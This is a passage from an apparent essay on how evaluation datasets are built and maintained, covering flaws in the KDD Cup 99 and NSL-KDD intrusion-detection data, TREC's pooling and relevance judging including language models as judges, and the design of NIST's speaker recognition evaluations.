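A dataset's steward is a person or body with the duty and the money to correct errors, issue numbered versions, warn users of known faults and eventually retire the data. To retire a dataset, the steward announces that a particular use is no longer supported and names a replacement, but keeps a copy so that others can check old results. Network data are especially hard to maintain. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, notes that changing traffic and attacks call for constant updates, while a fair comparison between systems requires data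 that stay fixed. Dated versions are a reasonable compromise if someone keeps issuing them.

### How the traffic became a table

In 1999 a data mining conference, KDD-99, used the 1998 traffic for its contest, the KDD Cup. The task was to write a program that separates attacks from normal connections. Standard data mining programs read tables, and the training traffic was about four gigabytes of compressed packets, so Salvatore Stolfo and four colleagues converted it. (One of the four, Philip Chan, later wrote the 2003 study of artifacts with Mahoney.)

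According to the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, each row of the table describes one connection, and the seven weeks of training traffic yielded about five million rows. Each row has a label, either "normal" or the name of an attack, and 41 features of three kinds:

- Basic features include the length of the connection, the network service and the number of bytes sent each way.
- Content features come from the data sent, such as the number of failed logins.
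- Traffic features count related connections, such as those to the same machine in the past two seconds. To catch slow scans, another set of counts covers the last 100 connections to the machine, however long they took.

The table omits the time of each connection, the addresses of both machines, the packets and the logs kept by the target machines. Without times and addresses, nobody can group the rows into attacks or count false alarms per day, as the laboratory did in 1999. The laboratory launched only a few hundred attacks in 1998, but the training table has 3.9 million attack rows because one flooding attack can produce a very large number of them. Attacks are rare on a real network, but they make up about 80% of all rows in the table, so a program that labeled every row an attack would be right about four times out of five.

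MIT Lincoln Laboratory had also told participants to treat the first two weeks of training traffic as "alpha" data, because the simulation had not yet stabilized, and to do their final training on later weeks. The table has no column for the week, so its users cannot easily follow that advice. They also cannot test a method that needs information about the traffic beyond the 41 features. Stolfo and colleagues designed some of those features to help separate attacks from normal connections, so a high score partly reflects the designers' knowledge of attacks.

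The organizers maintained the data while the contest was running. Some participants found wrong labels in the test table, and two of them, Ramesh Agarwal and Mahesh Joshi, analyzed the errors in detail. UC San Diego's *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* reports that the organizers scored every entry against corrected labels.

### The 2007 warning

In *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, a letter to the data mining newsletter KDnuggets, Brugger (2007) asked researchers to stop using the table. Brugger also wanted the KDD Cup and UCI websites to post a warning, and reviewers to mark down or reject papers that relied on the table alone. Security researchers had mostly lost faith in the data by then, and several had told Brugger they would reject any paper based only on the DARPA traffic. But data miners were still publishing results from the data in respectable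 journals and conferences.

Part of Brugger's technical argument does not apply to the table. Brugger wrote that all the malicious packets had time-to-live values that almost no harmless packets had, and that this discredited the table by extension. But the table came from the 1998 traffic, not the 1999 traffic that Mahoney and Chan studied, and it has no column for time to live. Mahoney and Chan's time-to-live detector also missed most of the attacks. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), by Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, concludes that none of the table's 41 features is related to the artifacts Mahoney and Chan found.

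McHugh's earlier objection to the false alarm rates does apply to the KDD Cup 99 table, because its normal rows come from the same unvalidated background traffic. Brugger had run Snort, a public signature detector, on the DARPA traffic and similarly concluded that the data were still useful for measuring detection but that any false alarm results were meaningless.

### Duplicate rows and easy scores

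Tavallaee and colleagues wanted to know why papers reported 98% detection with 1% false alarms when few commercial products used anomaly detection. They found that most rows in the KDD Cup 99 data were duplicates.

| Part of the table | Rows | Distinct rows | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93% |
| Training, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16% |
| Test, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88% |
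| Test, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 21% |

Two flooding attacks, smurf and neptune, make up more than 71% of the rows in the test table. Simpler methods can easily detect both, so most of a program's score comes from attacks that hardly require machine learning. Attacks that give an intruder control of a machine are usually more harmful but account for few rows, so a program can miss all of them and lose little accuracy.

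Tavallaee and colleagues measured how easy the table was by training seven standard learning methods, at their default settings, on each of three random samples of 50,000 rows. All 21 resulting classifiers correctly labeled 98% of the training table and 87% of the test table, which left new methods very little room to do better.

Many papers made the test easier still by drawing both their training and test data from the training table. Because that table has so many duplicates, most test rows in a random split have exact copies among the training rows, which contaminates the test. These papers also left out the 14 attack types that the organizers had put only in the test table, so they did not test detectors on new attacks, which the DARPA evaluations had found hardest to detect.

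A single repeated row could also distort the comparison between methods. In another experiment, a support vector machine, one of the seven methods, scored 65% on the original test table, far below the others. Tavallaee and colleagues traced much of its low score to one very common row that it misclassified.

### What NSL-KDD repaired

Tavallaee and colleagues released a corrected version, NSL-KDD. They deleted the duplicates, then sorted the remaining rows by how many of the 21 classifiers had labeled them correctly and sampled more heavily from the difficult groups. They kept all 407 of the hardest training rows but only 62,557 of the million or so that every classifier got right. The new version has 125,973 training rows and 22,544 test rows, which is small enough for everyone to use the same complete set. The classifiers' scores are also more spread out, and a single row no longer lowers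 the support vector machine's score so much.

The new version could not restore the missing times, addresses and packets, or make the simulated traffic realistic. Its creators acknowledged that it "may not be a perfect representative of existing real networks", but still recommended it for comparing methods.

Their sampling also introduced a bias. Suppose an old classifier and a new one each label 900 of 1,000 rows correctly, and their errors are unrelated. An evaluator builds a harder test from the 100 rows the old classifier got wrong and 100 it got right. The old classifier now scores 50% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally good. The effect in NSL-KDD is probably much smaller, because different classifiers make many of the same errors. It still favors new methods over the seven standard ones, several of which often serve as baselines.

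### How far researchers still use the data

Three recent reviews counted datasets in different parts of the literature. *A Systematic Literature Review on Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ahmed, Mostafa and colleagues, 2026) searched three large digital libraries. *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense* (Chizari, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also included work on malware, phishing and other threats, for which these data would be useless. Goldschmidt and Chudá looked only at leading security conferences.

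| Review | Papers published | Papers reviewed | Used NSL-KDD | Used KDD Cup 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2022 to May 2025 | 125 | 43 (34%) | 14 (11%) |
| Chizari and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | 99 | 10 (10%) | not listed |
| Goldschmidt and Chudá | 2020 to 2023 | 45 | 3 (7%) | 1 (2%) |

Some papers in the first review may have used both datasets, so between 34% and 46% used at least one. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) cites an earlier count of 66% among 39 studies from 2017 to 2020. Use may be falling, although the reviews selected papers differently. The contrast between the first and last rows of the table suggests that strict reviewers can largely end the use of a discredited dataset in their own conferences, as Brugger hoped, while its use continues elsewhere.

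The KDD Cup 99 data are free and familiar, with many earlier scores to compare against, and they come labeled and ready for a learning program. That ready-to-use form seems to have mattered a lot from the start. DARPA's 1999 traffic had more attack types and included training weeks without attacks, but it was available only in raw form, and Goldschmidt and Chudá report that it never attracted much attention. They attribute the success of KDD Cup 99 to its practicality, the respected organization behind it and the lack of alternatives. The last reason no longer applies, since 51 of the 89 datasets in their survey date from 2020 or later.

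Researchers have also been slow to adopt corrections to newer data. CIC-IDS2017, a Canadian dataset, was the most popular public dataset in the conference papers that Goldschmidt and Chudá surveyed. Other researchers had found duplicated packets, wrong labels and other errors in it and had published repaired versions, but most of its users still chose the original.

### Teaching and comparing methods

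Defenders of old data can argue that teaching a class or comparing two algorithms doesn't require realistic traffic. The argument holds for teaching. NSL-KDD fits on any laptop, and students can use its published faults to practice finding out why a score is too high. They need to know that the traffic is simulated, but the University of Granada's *KDD Cup 1999 data set* page lists the data's origin as "Real world".

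The argument is weaker for comparing methods. There is little reason to expect rankings to survive a change of data here, although they did when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. Removing the duplicates raised the support vector machine's accuracy and lowered that of the other six methods. Performance also varies a great deal between datasets. Ahmed and colleagues describe a detector that scored 98% and 99% on two newer datasets but 76% on a third. They also cite a paper that reported 100% accuracy on NSL-KDD using two standard methods. A later method cannot beat that score, even if it works much better on a real network.

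Old scores are also less comparable than they look, because researchers split the data differently. *Adaptive TreeHive* (2025) calls NSL-KDD the most popular benchmark in the field. It describes the full test table as validation data, used to check a system during development, and a harder table named KDDTest-21 as the final test. But KDDTest-21 is a subset of the full test table, so anyone who follows that arrangement can tune a system on every row of the final test.

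The data are still suitable for checking that a new program reproduces an old result, or for finding bugs before a serious experiment. Showing that a method detects intrusions well requires other evidence. None of the 125 papers in Ahmed and colleagues' review tested its system on a working network.

### Copies without a custodian

UCI last changed the table's original page, the UCI KDD Archive's *KDD Cup 1999 Data* (1999), eight years before Brugger asked for a warning. The current page at UCI's Machine Learning Repository credits the data to Stolfo, Fan and colleagues (1999), *KDD Cup 1999 Data*. It gives code to load the table, but its description has no warning either. Other listings omit or misstate where the data came from. OpenML's *KDDCup99_full* lists the source as unknown. *KDD Cup 99 dataset*, a 2025 record in the catalog of the German science library TIB, names the table's critics,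 Tavallaee and colleagues, as its authors.

NSL-KDD is in little better condition. The University of New Brunswick, where its creators worked, still recommends the dataset on its page, below a notice that it is unavailable. An unofficial copy remains on GitHub. *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (Henze, 2024) presents a public catalog meant to make such problems easier to find. In the catalog's entry for NSL-KDD, the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE advises researchers to use the dataset with reservations, "if at all". That is good advice, but someone who downloads the data elsewhere will not see it.

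In speech research, the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania looks after released data. It began in 1992 because DARPA's common-task programs needed a permanent body to store and distribute their data, according to a history by Cieri, Liberman and colleagues. Its initial grant covered five years, and it now also earns income from membership and license fees. Because the consortium knows who has licensed its data, it can tell them about errors. However, the fees and licenses deter some users, whereas anyone can download the KDD Cup table.

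Network research also has organizations that maintain datasets, but none took charge of the KDD Cup 99 table. CAIDA, a center for internet measurement, offers more than 100 datasets. IMPACT, a repository with more than 450, is open only to researchers in the United States and a few other approved places. Even a long-lived collection can become less useful if nobody maintains its labels. MAWILab has drawn on 15 minutes of real internet traffic a day since 2001, but Goldschmidt and Chudá think the detectors that label it are probably outdated, and since 2021 only a few days of traffic a year have been labeled.

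### What to settle before release

A sponsor cannot recall a dataset once people have copied it, so the sponsor should appoint a custodian and set aside money for the years after the program ends. The custodian needs a way to receive error reports and a permanent web address that leads to the latest version. A license can require anyone who republishes or converts the data to link to that address and keep the warnings. Such a requirement would have mattered for the 1998 traffic because most later users worked with the converted table rather than the laboratory's files.

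The release should also include fixed training and test sets, the official scoring program, and a statement of which conclusions the data can support. Goldschmidt and Chudá found that most datasets come with no discussion of their limits, although their creators fully control the documentation. Before release, the sponsor can look for duplicate rows and run a few standard methods at their default settings, as Tavallaee and colleagues did for KDD Cup 99 ten years after its release. If every method gets nearly everything right, the test is too easy to publish as a benchmark.

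The sponsor should also set a date for reviewing the data and decide what would justify retiring it, such as a serious artifact or scores too close to perfect to separate good methods from better ones. Journals and conferences could then cite an official retirement notice, instead of a letter in a newsletter, when they reject a paper. The notice will work better if a replacement is ready and just as easy to download.

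## Reference answers that can judge later systems, and how TREC builds them

Lincoln Laboratory knew which sessions in its traffic were attacks because it had launched them itself, but the organizers of a search test need people to read documents and decide which ones satisfy each request. When TREC began in 1992, its first collection had 742,611 documents from newspapers, newswires, computer magazines and government publications, far too many to read. Harman calculated in *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* that checking every document against 100 search requests would have taken more than 74 million judgments. At 30 seconds each, one person would have needed about 300 years of full-time work.

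Reading a random sample would not have helped. If 200 documents in the collection satisfy a request, a random sample of 1,500 contains fewer than 0.5 of them on average.

### Pooling

NIST instead let the competing systems choose what people would read. This method, called pooling, comes from a 1975 report by Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen. In 1992 it had five steps:

1. People who use search systems in their work write topics. A topic is a statement of what someone wants to know, with a rule for what counts as relevant. For a topic on rail strikes, a relevant document had to give the location and, if the strike had begun, its length so far and the state of the negotiations.
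2. NIST sends the documents and topics to the participating groups. Each group turns the topics into queries in its own way and sends back a run, which is a ranked list of documents for every topic.
3. For each topic, NIST merges the top 100 documents from the runs, removes duplicates and sorts what is left by document number. This is the pool. Its order gives no hint of which system found a document.
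4. One person, the assessor, reads the whole pool for a topic and marks each document relevant or not relevant.
5. NIST scores every run against these judgments. It counts any document outside the pool as not relevant.

The documents, topics and judgments together make up a test collection, which other researchers can use to score new systems.

In 1992 assessors read an average of 1,462 documents per topic, or 0.2% of the collection. The systems had found surprisingly different documents. On the main task, 33 runs could have supplied at most 3,300 different documents per topic, and they supplied 1,279, even though several runs came from the same group or used the same basic software. Harman considered this a good sign because varied systems find more of the relevant documents. But it also suggests that one more system would have added documents that nobody had read.

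### Average precision, and a system that arrives late

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system retrieved. TREC's most common measure, average precision, combines the two and rewards systems for putting relevant documents near the top. For one topic it is

AP = (1/R) Σ P(k) · rel(k)

where R is the number of known relevant documents, k is a position in the ranked list, P(k) is the precision of the first k documents, and rel(k) is 1 if the document at position k is relevant and 0 if it is not. In other words, the evaluator notes the precision at each position where a relevant document appears, adds these values up and divides by R. A relevant document that the system never retrieves adds nothing. Mean average precision (MAP) is the average over all topics.

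Suppose systems A, B and C each return four documents for a topic, and the evaluator pools the top three from each. The pool contains documents 1 to 5, and the assessor marks 1, 2 and 4 as relevant. System A has relevant documents in positions 1, 2 and 4, so its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92.

A year later someone builds system D. Its top result is document 7, which is relevant but which no earlier system found. The three known relevant documents come next. This ranking is perfect, but the evaluator counts document 7 as a mistake because it has no judgment.

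| System | Documents returned, in order | Official score | Score if document 7 counts as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| B | 2, 5, 1, 6 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| C | 3, 4, 5, 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| D | 7, 1, 2, 4 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Officially, D is well behind A. If D had contributed to the pool, the assessor would have read document 7 and D would have won easily. The missing judgment did not distort the comparison of the original three systems, because counting document 7 as relevant lowers all their scores by a quarter.

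### Fair collections and reusable collections

Voorhees (2020), in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, calls a collection fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped build it, and reusable if it is also fair to systems that did not. The collection in the example is fair to A, B and C but not reusable, because it puts D in the wrong place. Participants in a single year's test need only fairness, but everyone who downloads the data afterwards needs the collection to be reusable. Reusability makes the expense of human judging worthwhile, because researchers can try many versions of a system without paying anyone to read the results.

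Judgments can become unfair to some systems if the organizers try too hard to save money. In 2017 TREC tried a method that has assessors judge more documents from whichever runs have been supplying relevant ones. It finds many relevant documents for little work, but it can concentrate on one run and neglect the rest. In a simulation on older data, with about 300 judgments per topic, one topic had 324 relevant documents, and a single run had 98 of them in its top 100. A third of the relevant documents that the method found for that topic came from that run. When Voorhees ranked systems by precision in the top ten results, the method moved one run down 11 places compared with the full judgments, whereas a random sampling method moved no run down more than one. When systems were ranked by average precision, the sampling method did worse, with a largest drop of seven places against two. Voorhees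 concluded that a collection should be built to have an unbiased set of relevant documents, which may not be the largest set.

Organizers cannot test reusability directly when they build a collection, because the later systems do not exist yet. Instead, they can treat one participant as a later system, using the leave-out-uniques test that the Australian researcher Justin Zobel introduced in 1998. The evaluator picks a group, deletes from the judgments every relevant document that only this group's runs put into the pool, and rescores the group. In the example, only C put document 4 into the pool. Without that judgment, C's score falls from 0.33 to 0.13, so a later system like C would have scored much too low.

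*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports the average change for several TREC collections. It was 0.8% for TREC-8, the main collection of 1999. Replacing the assessors can change scores by about as much, so NIST regarded the collection as reusable. The average changes were 6.3% and 8.0% for two collections that tested searching across languages, which called for more caution. A serious weakness of the test is that removing one group changes very little if all the participants use similar methods, because they find and miss the same documents.

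### Pools that are too small

This weakness became important as collections grew. In 2005 NIST reused 50 old topics with a new collection of 1,033,461 newswire stories, about twice as many documents as the earlier collection for those topics. Fifty runs each contributed their top 55 documents to the pool. The runs used varied methods, and people adjusted the searches in some of them, so NIST expected the pool to be good.

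One run's score dropped far more than any other's in the leave-out-uniques test. Sabir Research, Buckley's company, had built the run's queries from words common in the relevant documents of the older collection, while most systems relied on the words of the topic itself. The run scored only slightly above the median, yet 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pools were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. Without them, its score fell 24%, from 0.266 to 0.202. The next largest drop was 12%, for the best run in the test.

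Buckley and colleagues then compared the relevant documents in the two collections. On average, a word from a topic's title appeared in 72% of the relevant documents in the new collection and 59% of those in the old one. The figure was higher in the new collection for 48 of the 50 topics. Among the relevant documents that only the Sabir run had found, the figure was 53%.

Their explanation is that documents containing the title words crowd other relevant documents out of the pool. Most search systems rank documents with the title words first. If 60 documents in a collection contain all the title words, a pool that takes a system's top 100 has room for 40 others, some of which will be relevant. In a collection three times as large, about 180 documents contain all the title words, and they fill the pool. The assessors then never see relevant documents that express the same idea in different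 words, and a later system that finds them gets no credit.

The evidence depends heavily on one unusual run, and different people judged the two collections. But a change of assessors is unlikely to explain why title words became more common in nearly every topic, and the 405 extra documents show directly that the other 49 runs had missed a lot. The problem was probably worse in TREC's collections of 25 million web pages, where title words remained very common in documents that systems ranked around 1,000th, far below the ranks assessors would read. The 2005 web collection still did fairly well in the leave-out-uniques test, with an average change of 3.9%, because most of its runs searched for title words and so shared the bias. Buckley and colleagues thought these collections were fine for comparing systems that emphasize title words, but not for testing other kinds of systems.

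A high share of title words does not prove that a collection is biased. In a small web collection from 1999, the share was 85%, but when researchers searched for relevant documents that the original pools had missed, they found fewer than one per topic.

### Neural systems on a 1999 collection

Neural search systems gave NIST a chance to test reusability with systems actually built after the collections. They can match a query to a passage that has the same meaning but different words, so some researchers expected them to find many relevant documents that the systems of the 1990s had missed, and to score low on the old collections as a result.

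Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tried this on TREC-8, which has about 525,000 documents, 50 topics and 86,830 judgments. They produced five new runs, two with a standard word-matching formula and three with neural models. They made new pools from the top 50 documents of each of these runs and of 52 runs from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pools. NIST assessors judged the 3,842 documents in the new pools that nobody had judged. They first reviewed the original assessor's decisions on each topic to learn how that person had interpreted it, and they did not know which system had found which document.

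Only 158 of the 3,842 documents were relevant, compared with 4,728 known relevant documents in the original collection. Eighteen topics had none of the 158. No run had found more than 23 of them, or about one for every two topics.

The researchers scored all 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the enlarged set, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. To calculate τ, one checks every pair of systems to see whether both rankings put them in the same order:

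τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For rankings by mean average precision, τ was 0.9933, so only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order. For rankings by precision in the top ten results, it was 0.9991. Rankings on single topics were less stable. On one topic, a neural run rose 53 places, although its score was close to zero both before and after.

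The experiment's biggest weakness is that its neural runs were not very good. The researchers had trained the models on other data and did not tune them for this collection, and the runs ranked 52nd, 85th and 96th under the original judgments. A stronger system might find more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues reply that, on many topics, it would also have to rank many of these above the known relevant documents before its score became badly misleading. This is a good argument, but the result is direct evidence only about the kinds of systems they tried.

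TREC-8 also had 13 manual runs among its original runs, an advantage that later collections often lack. In a manual run, people help with the search, for example by reading results and rewriting queries. Only these runs had found 1,131 of the relevant documents. When Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents and tried to recover them with the neural runs and the remaining automatic ones, they recovered fewer than 100. The ranking of systems still hardly changed without the missing documents (τ was 0.98), partly because the manual runs were good enough to stay on top.

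Few sponsors could afford to repeat this for a modern collection. TREC-8 was among the most expensive collections TREC ever built, and it is small by current standards. In 2021 TREC's Deep Learning task used a collection nearly four times as large as the previous year's. Voorhees reports in *What Gets Measured Gets Done* that for 40 of its 57 topics, more than half of the documents that assessors read were relevant. Clearly, many more relevant documents remained unread, and systems could fill their top ten with relevant documents so easily that the scores no longer separated good systems from better ones. NIST discourages the use of the 2021 collection, according to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), whereas the KDD Cup 99 table never had such an official warning.

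### Assessors who disagree

A more basic objection is that relevance is a matter of opinion. If a different assessor would have marked different documents as relevant, both the reference answers and the scores look arbitrary.

Assessors disagree about which documents are relevant. For 48 topics from 1995, NIST had two more people judge a large sample of the documents in each pool. Researchers measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both people mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks as relevant. Voorhees studied these judgments and found an overlap of about 0.36, which is what two people would have if they each marked 100 documents and agreed on 53. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) also found high inconsistency in many other test collections, and treated it as error by the assessors.

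Voorhees replies in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a test collection is meant to compare systems, so disagreement between assessors matters only if it changes the order of the systems. Voorhees ranked the 1995 runs many times, using a different mixture of the three assessors' judgments each time. The scores changed, but the order stayed much the same. NIST gives the average τ between rankings as 0.938, while Parry and colleagues list the study's result as 0.890. On either figure, at least 94% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. This is probably because people disagree mostly about borderline documents. A strict assessor lowers the scores of all the systems that retrieved those documents, and the remaining differences tend to average out over dozens of topics.

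This defense works for random disagreement but not for a consistent preference for the kind of document that one type of system finds, which is why Voorhees considers bias much worse than missing judgments.

It also applies only to rankings. Because scores depend on the assessor and the documents, comparing a group's scores from one year to the next is meaningless. To find out whether search had improved, researchers at Cornell University kept a working copy of the system they had entered in each of the first eight TRECs and ran all eight on every year's collection. *TREC* (Voorhees, 2007) reports that the latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. From 2022 to 2025, NIST's video search task used a simpler version of the same idea. The organizers repeated a fixed set of queries each year alongside new ones, according to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* (2025).

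Parry and colleagues checked whether Voorhees's result still holds for modern collections, where topics are often just short questions with no explanation of what the user wants. Eight academics rejudged documents from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning task, with two assigned to each topic. The overlap was only 0.15, partly because four grades of relevance left more room for disagreement. The ranking of systems was still stable, with a τ of 0.897.

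But some systems fell far under the new judgments, especially some that used commercial language models or had learned from them. Researchers have used this collection so heavily that their systems may have adapted to the opinions of its original assessors. Parry and colleagues also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, on a measure of the top ten results where 1 is perfect. The new assessors scored about 0.81, and the best current systems score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored 0.9 would probably be better at predicting what one assessor thought in 2019, and no more useful to anyone else. Voorhees similarly advises, "Do not interpret measurement error as super-human effectiveness".

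### How tracks open and close

TREC drops worn-out tasks. In its first two years it had two tasks: ad hoc search, which uses new topics on a fixed set of documents, and routing, which uses fixed topics on new documents as they arrive. Since 1994 it has added more specialized tasks, called tracks. Volunteers propose and run them, and a program committee chooses among the proposals. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) asks proposers what they expect to learn, who will take part and whether the track will produce a reusable collection. The choice depends on the interests of participants and sponsors as well as on the problem itself.

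The original ad hoc task ended in 1999, after eight years. Question answering started the same year and ran until 2007, and the task changed almost every year. At first systems returned a passage containing the answer, later they had to give the exact answer, and eventually they had to answer series of related questions. By 2020, TREC had built about 200 test collections, according to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC)*. Researchers can keep using a collection after its track closes, though the program no longer depends on it.

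The arrangement also allows TREC to start a task quickly. In April 2020 it began a series on scientific articles about COVID-19, with 56 teams in the first round. Over five rounds the collection grew from about 47,000 articles to 191,000, and people with biomedical training made about 69,000 judgments. Because NIST released the judgments after each round, a team could have raised its next score by returning articles it already knew were relevant. The organizers therefore removed all articles that had already been judged from the results before scoring a new round.

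### What TREC was worth

NIST hired the research institute RTI International in 2008 to estimate TREC's economic value. The resulting report, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), estimated the benefits to search researchers at $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar invested.

The economists compared what happened with a scenario in which TREC had never existed and no other public body had done its job. They used contingent valuation, which meant asking researchers what TREC's data, methods and workshops had been worth to them. Of the 404 people who replied, 93 worked in the United States, including 28 at companies that accounted for 58% of American corporate spending on search research. The American answers added up to $105 million in benefits from 1991 to 2009, or $153 million when scaled up to cover organizations that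 had not replied. The costs were $30 million, or about $1.5 million a year, and nearly all of that was spent on running TREC.

Money is worth more the earlier it arrives, so the economists discounted all the figures by 7% a year back to 1991. The benefits came to $53 million without scaling and $81 million with it, against costs of $16 million, giving benefit-to-cost ratios of 3.35 and 5.07. The ratios differ only because of the scaling, so the gap between them does not measure how accurate the survey answers were.

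Those answers are the weak point, because nearly all of the American respondents had used TREC's collections, and they didn't have to pay the value they named for a program they liked. It is also hard to estimate what research would have cost without data that everyone in the field had used for 17 years. But even if the respondents overstated the value threefold, the lower estimate would still slightly exceed the costs. The ratio also leaves out researchers in other countries and everyone who uses a search engine. Rowe and colleagues estimated separately that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches between 1999 and 2009. This estimate is much more speculative, because it relies on researchers' guesses that TREC was responsible for about a third of the improvement in web search. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search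 research but told the economists that it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind the web in size.

### Language models as judges

The expense of human judging is still a problem. In its call for 2027 tracks, NIST wrote that it tries to support manual assessment for as many tracks as possible but cannot predict its resources that far ahead. A large language model can judge thousands of documents quickly and cheaply, but search researchers have argued since about 2023 over whether it should be used this way.

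Supporters of using model judgments point to how well they reproduce the system rankings that human judgments give. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites studies in which the two sets of rankings correlated with a τ of 0.8 or more, and one in which models generally did better than crowdsourced workers. Models are often also more self-consistent than human assessors, according to *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025). In the largest comparison, which *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarizes, Upadhyay and colleagues found that model and reference judgments ranked systems in nearly the same order overall, though they agreed less on individual topics.

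Voorhees was doubtful and tested the idea on TREC-8, with a model judging about 80,000 of the documents that people had judged in 1999. Its overlap with the original assessors was 0.356, almost the same as between two people in the earlier study. The rankings had a τ of 0.880, meaning that about 6% of pairs changed order, which was a success by the usual standards. But the manual runs moved a lot, and one fell 74 places out of 129 on mean average precision. The ten best runs at TREC-8 were all manual, so the model's judgments were least reliable for the type of run that included the best ones. This has little effect on τ because most pairs consist of two ordinary automatic runs.

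Other critics have found signs that models make the same mistakes. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) cites work by Fröbe and colleagues showing that models' judgments match one another more than they match those of human assessors. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines models' tendency to rate documents too highly, and cites a 2024 study by Alaofi and colleagues in which models could be fooled into labeling a document as relevant. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) reports that some researchers conclude models should not fully replace people as the source of reference answers.

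I think the critics are right about replacement, for a reason that

 also explains the trouble with small pools. Many search systems now use language models to rank documents. If a system ranks them with the same model that later judges them, it gets an excellent score however bad the model's opinions are. A system that is better than the judge loses points wherever the two disagree. Such judgments may be fair to today's systems, which resemble the judge, and still fail for a later system that works differently. Adding more topics or more documents does not fix this.

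The case for using models is stronger where human judgments are hard to reuse. Many current tasks require a written answer instead of a list of documents. In the TREC RAG Track, for example, systems find passages and write an answer that cites them. Pooling cannot help because a later system will write different sentences, which no assessor has read. TREC's question answering track had the same problem 20 years ago. For questions that called for a definition, an assessor listed the facts a good answer should contain and checked which of them each answer included. The list could be reused, but a person had to check every new system's answers against it.

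A model can now do that checking while people still write the list. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes this arrangement for a 2025 TREC track on helping readers judge whether news is trustworthy. For one set of 33 runs, the model's ranking had a τ of 0.678 with the human ranking, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of about one pair in six. For another set of 26 runs, τ was 0.872, or disagreement on about one pair in sixteen. The second result is good enough for a researcher choosing between early versions of a system, but the first is too weak to decide which of two similar systems is better.

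Practice at TREC is mixed. The organizers of a 2025 track on predicting which language models can answer a given question used a model to grade the answers to 342 practice questions. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), they had originally planned to have NIST's assessors, who wrote the 50 test questions, grade a pool of answers to those questions. *LLMs as Assessors* proposes letting a model decide the cases where it is confident and sending the rest to people. That saves money but misses the cases where the model is confidently wrong. Organizers could find some of these errors by having people also judge a random sample of the confident decisions, with extra documents from the most unusual runs. Publishing the largest drop of any single run next to the value of τ could also help reveal them.

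## New hidden data and a fixed measure in NIST's speech evaluations

The organizers of a speaker recognition test know who made each telephone call, so they do not need assessors to settle the right answers, and few people would dispute those answers. NIST's problem was to make the test new each time, so that nobody could tune a system to it, but similar enough from year to year to show whether systems were getting better.

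NIST began the series in 1996, when nobody could compare results across the field. According to *Evaluations of Automatic Speaker Classification Systems*, most researchers at international workshops in 1994 and 1998 reported very good results on private recordings or on TIMIT, a collection of sentences read aloud. This frustrated people who wanted meaningful comparisons on realistic speech. NIST instead gave every participant the same telephone conversations.

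### One evaluation from plan to workshop

Each cycle started with a published plan and ended with a workshop, where NIST reported the official results and participants explained their methods. NIST's *1999 Speaker Recognition Evaluation Evaluation Plan* (1999), dated February, set a sign-up deadline of March 5. NIST would send out the recordings on five CD-ROMs on March 29, and participants had until April 19 to return their results. The workshop was scheduled for June 3 and 4.

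The main task was a series of yes-or-no trials. In each, the system received two one-minute samples of a target speaker's voice and a separate test recording, and had to decide whether the target spoke in that recording. There were about 250 male and 250 female targets and up to 4,000 test recordings, none much longer than a minute. NIST paired each recording with 11 targets of the same sex, for a total of up to 44,000 trials.

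NIST chose the number 11 for a statistical reason. It was most interested in systems whose false alarm rate was about a tenth of their miss rate. If such a system misses 10% of 1,000 target trials, it makes 100 misses. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it takes 10,000 impostor trials, in which someone other than the target is speaking, to produce 100 false alarms. With ten impostor trials for every target trial, NIST could therefore measure both rates about equally well.

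Participants had to judge each trial separately, without using information about other test recordings or other targets. NIST wanted systems that were ready for use, and a real user would not have a set of other test recordings to compare. Nobody could listen to the data before submitting results. Participants had to return answers for every trial in a test, and if they entered several systems, they had to name a primary one beforehand so that they could not pick the best performer afterward. They could get the 1998 test data free for practice.

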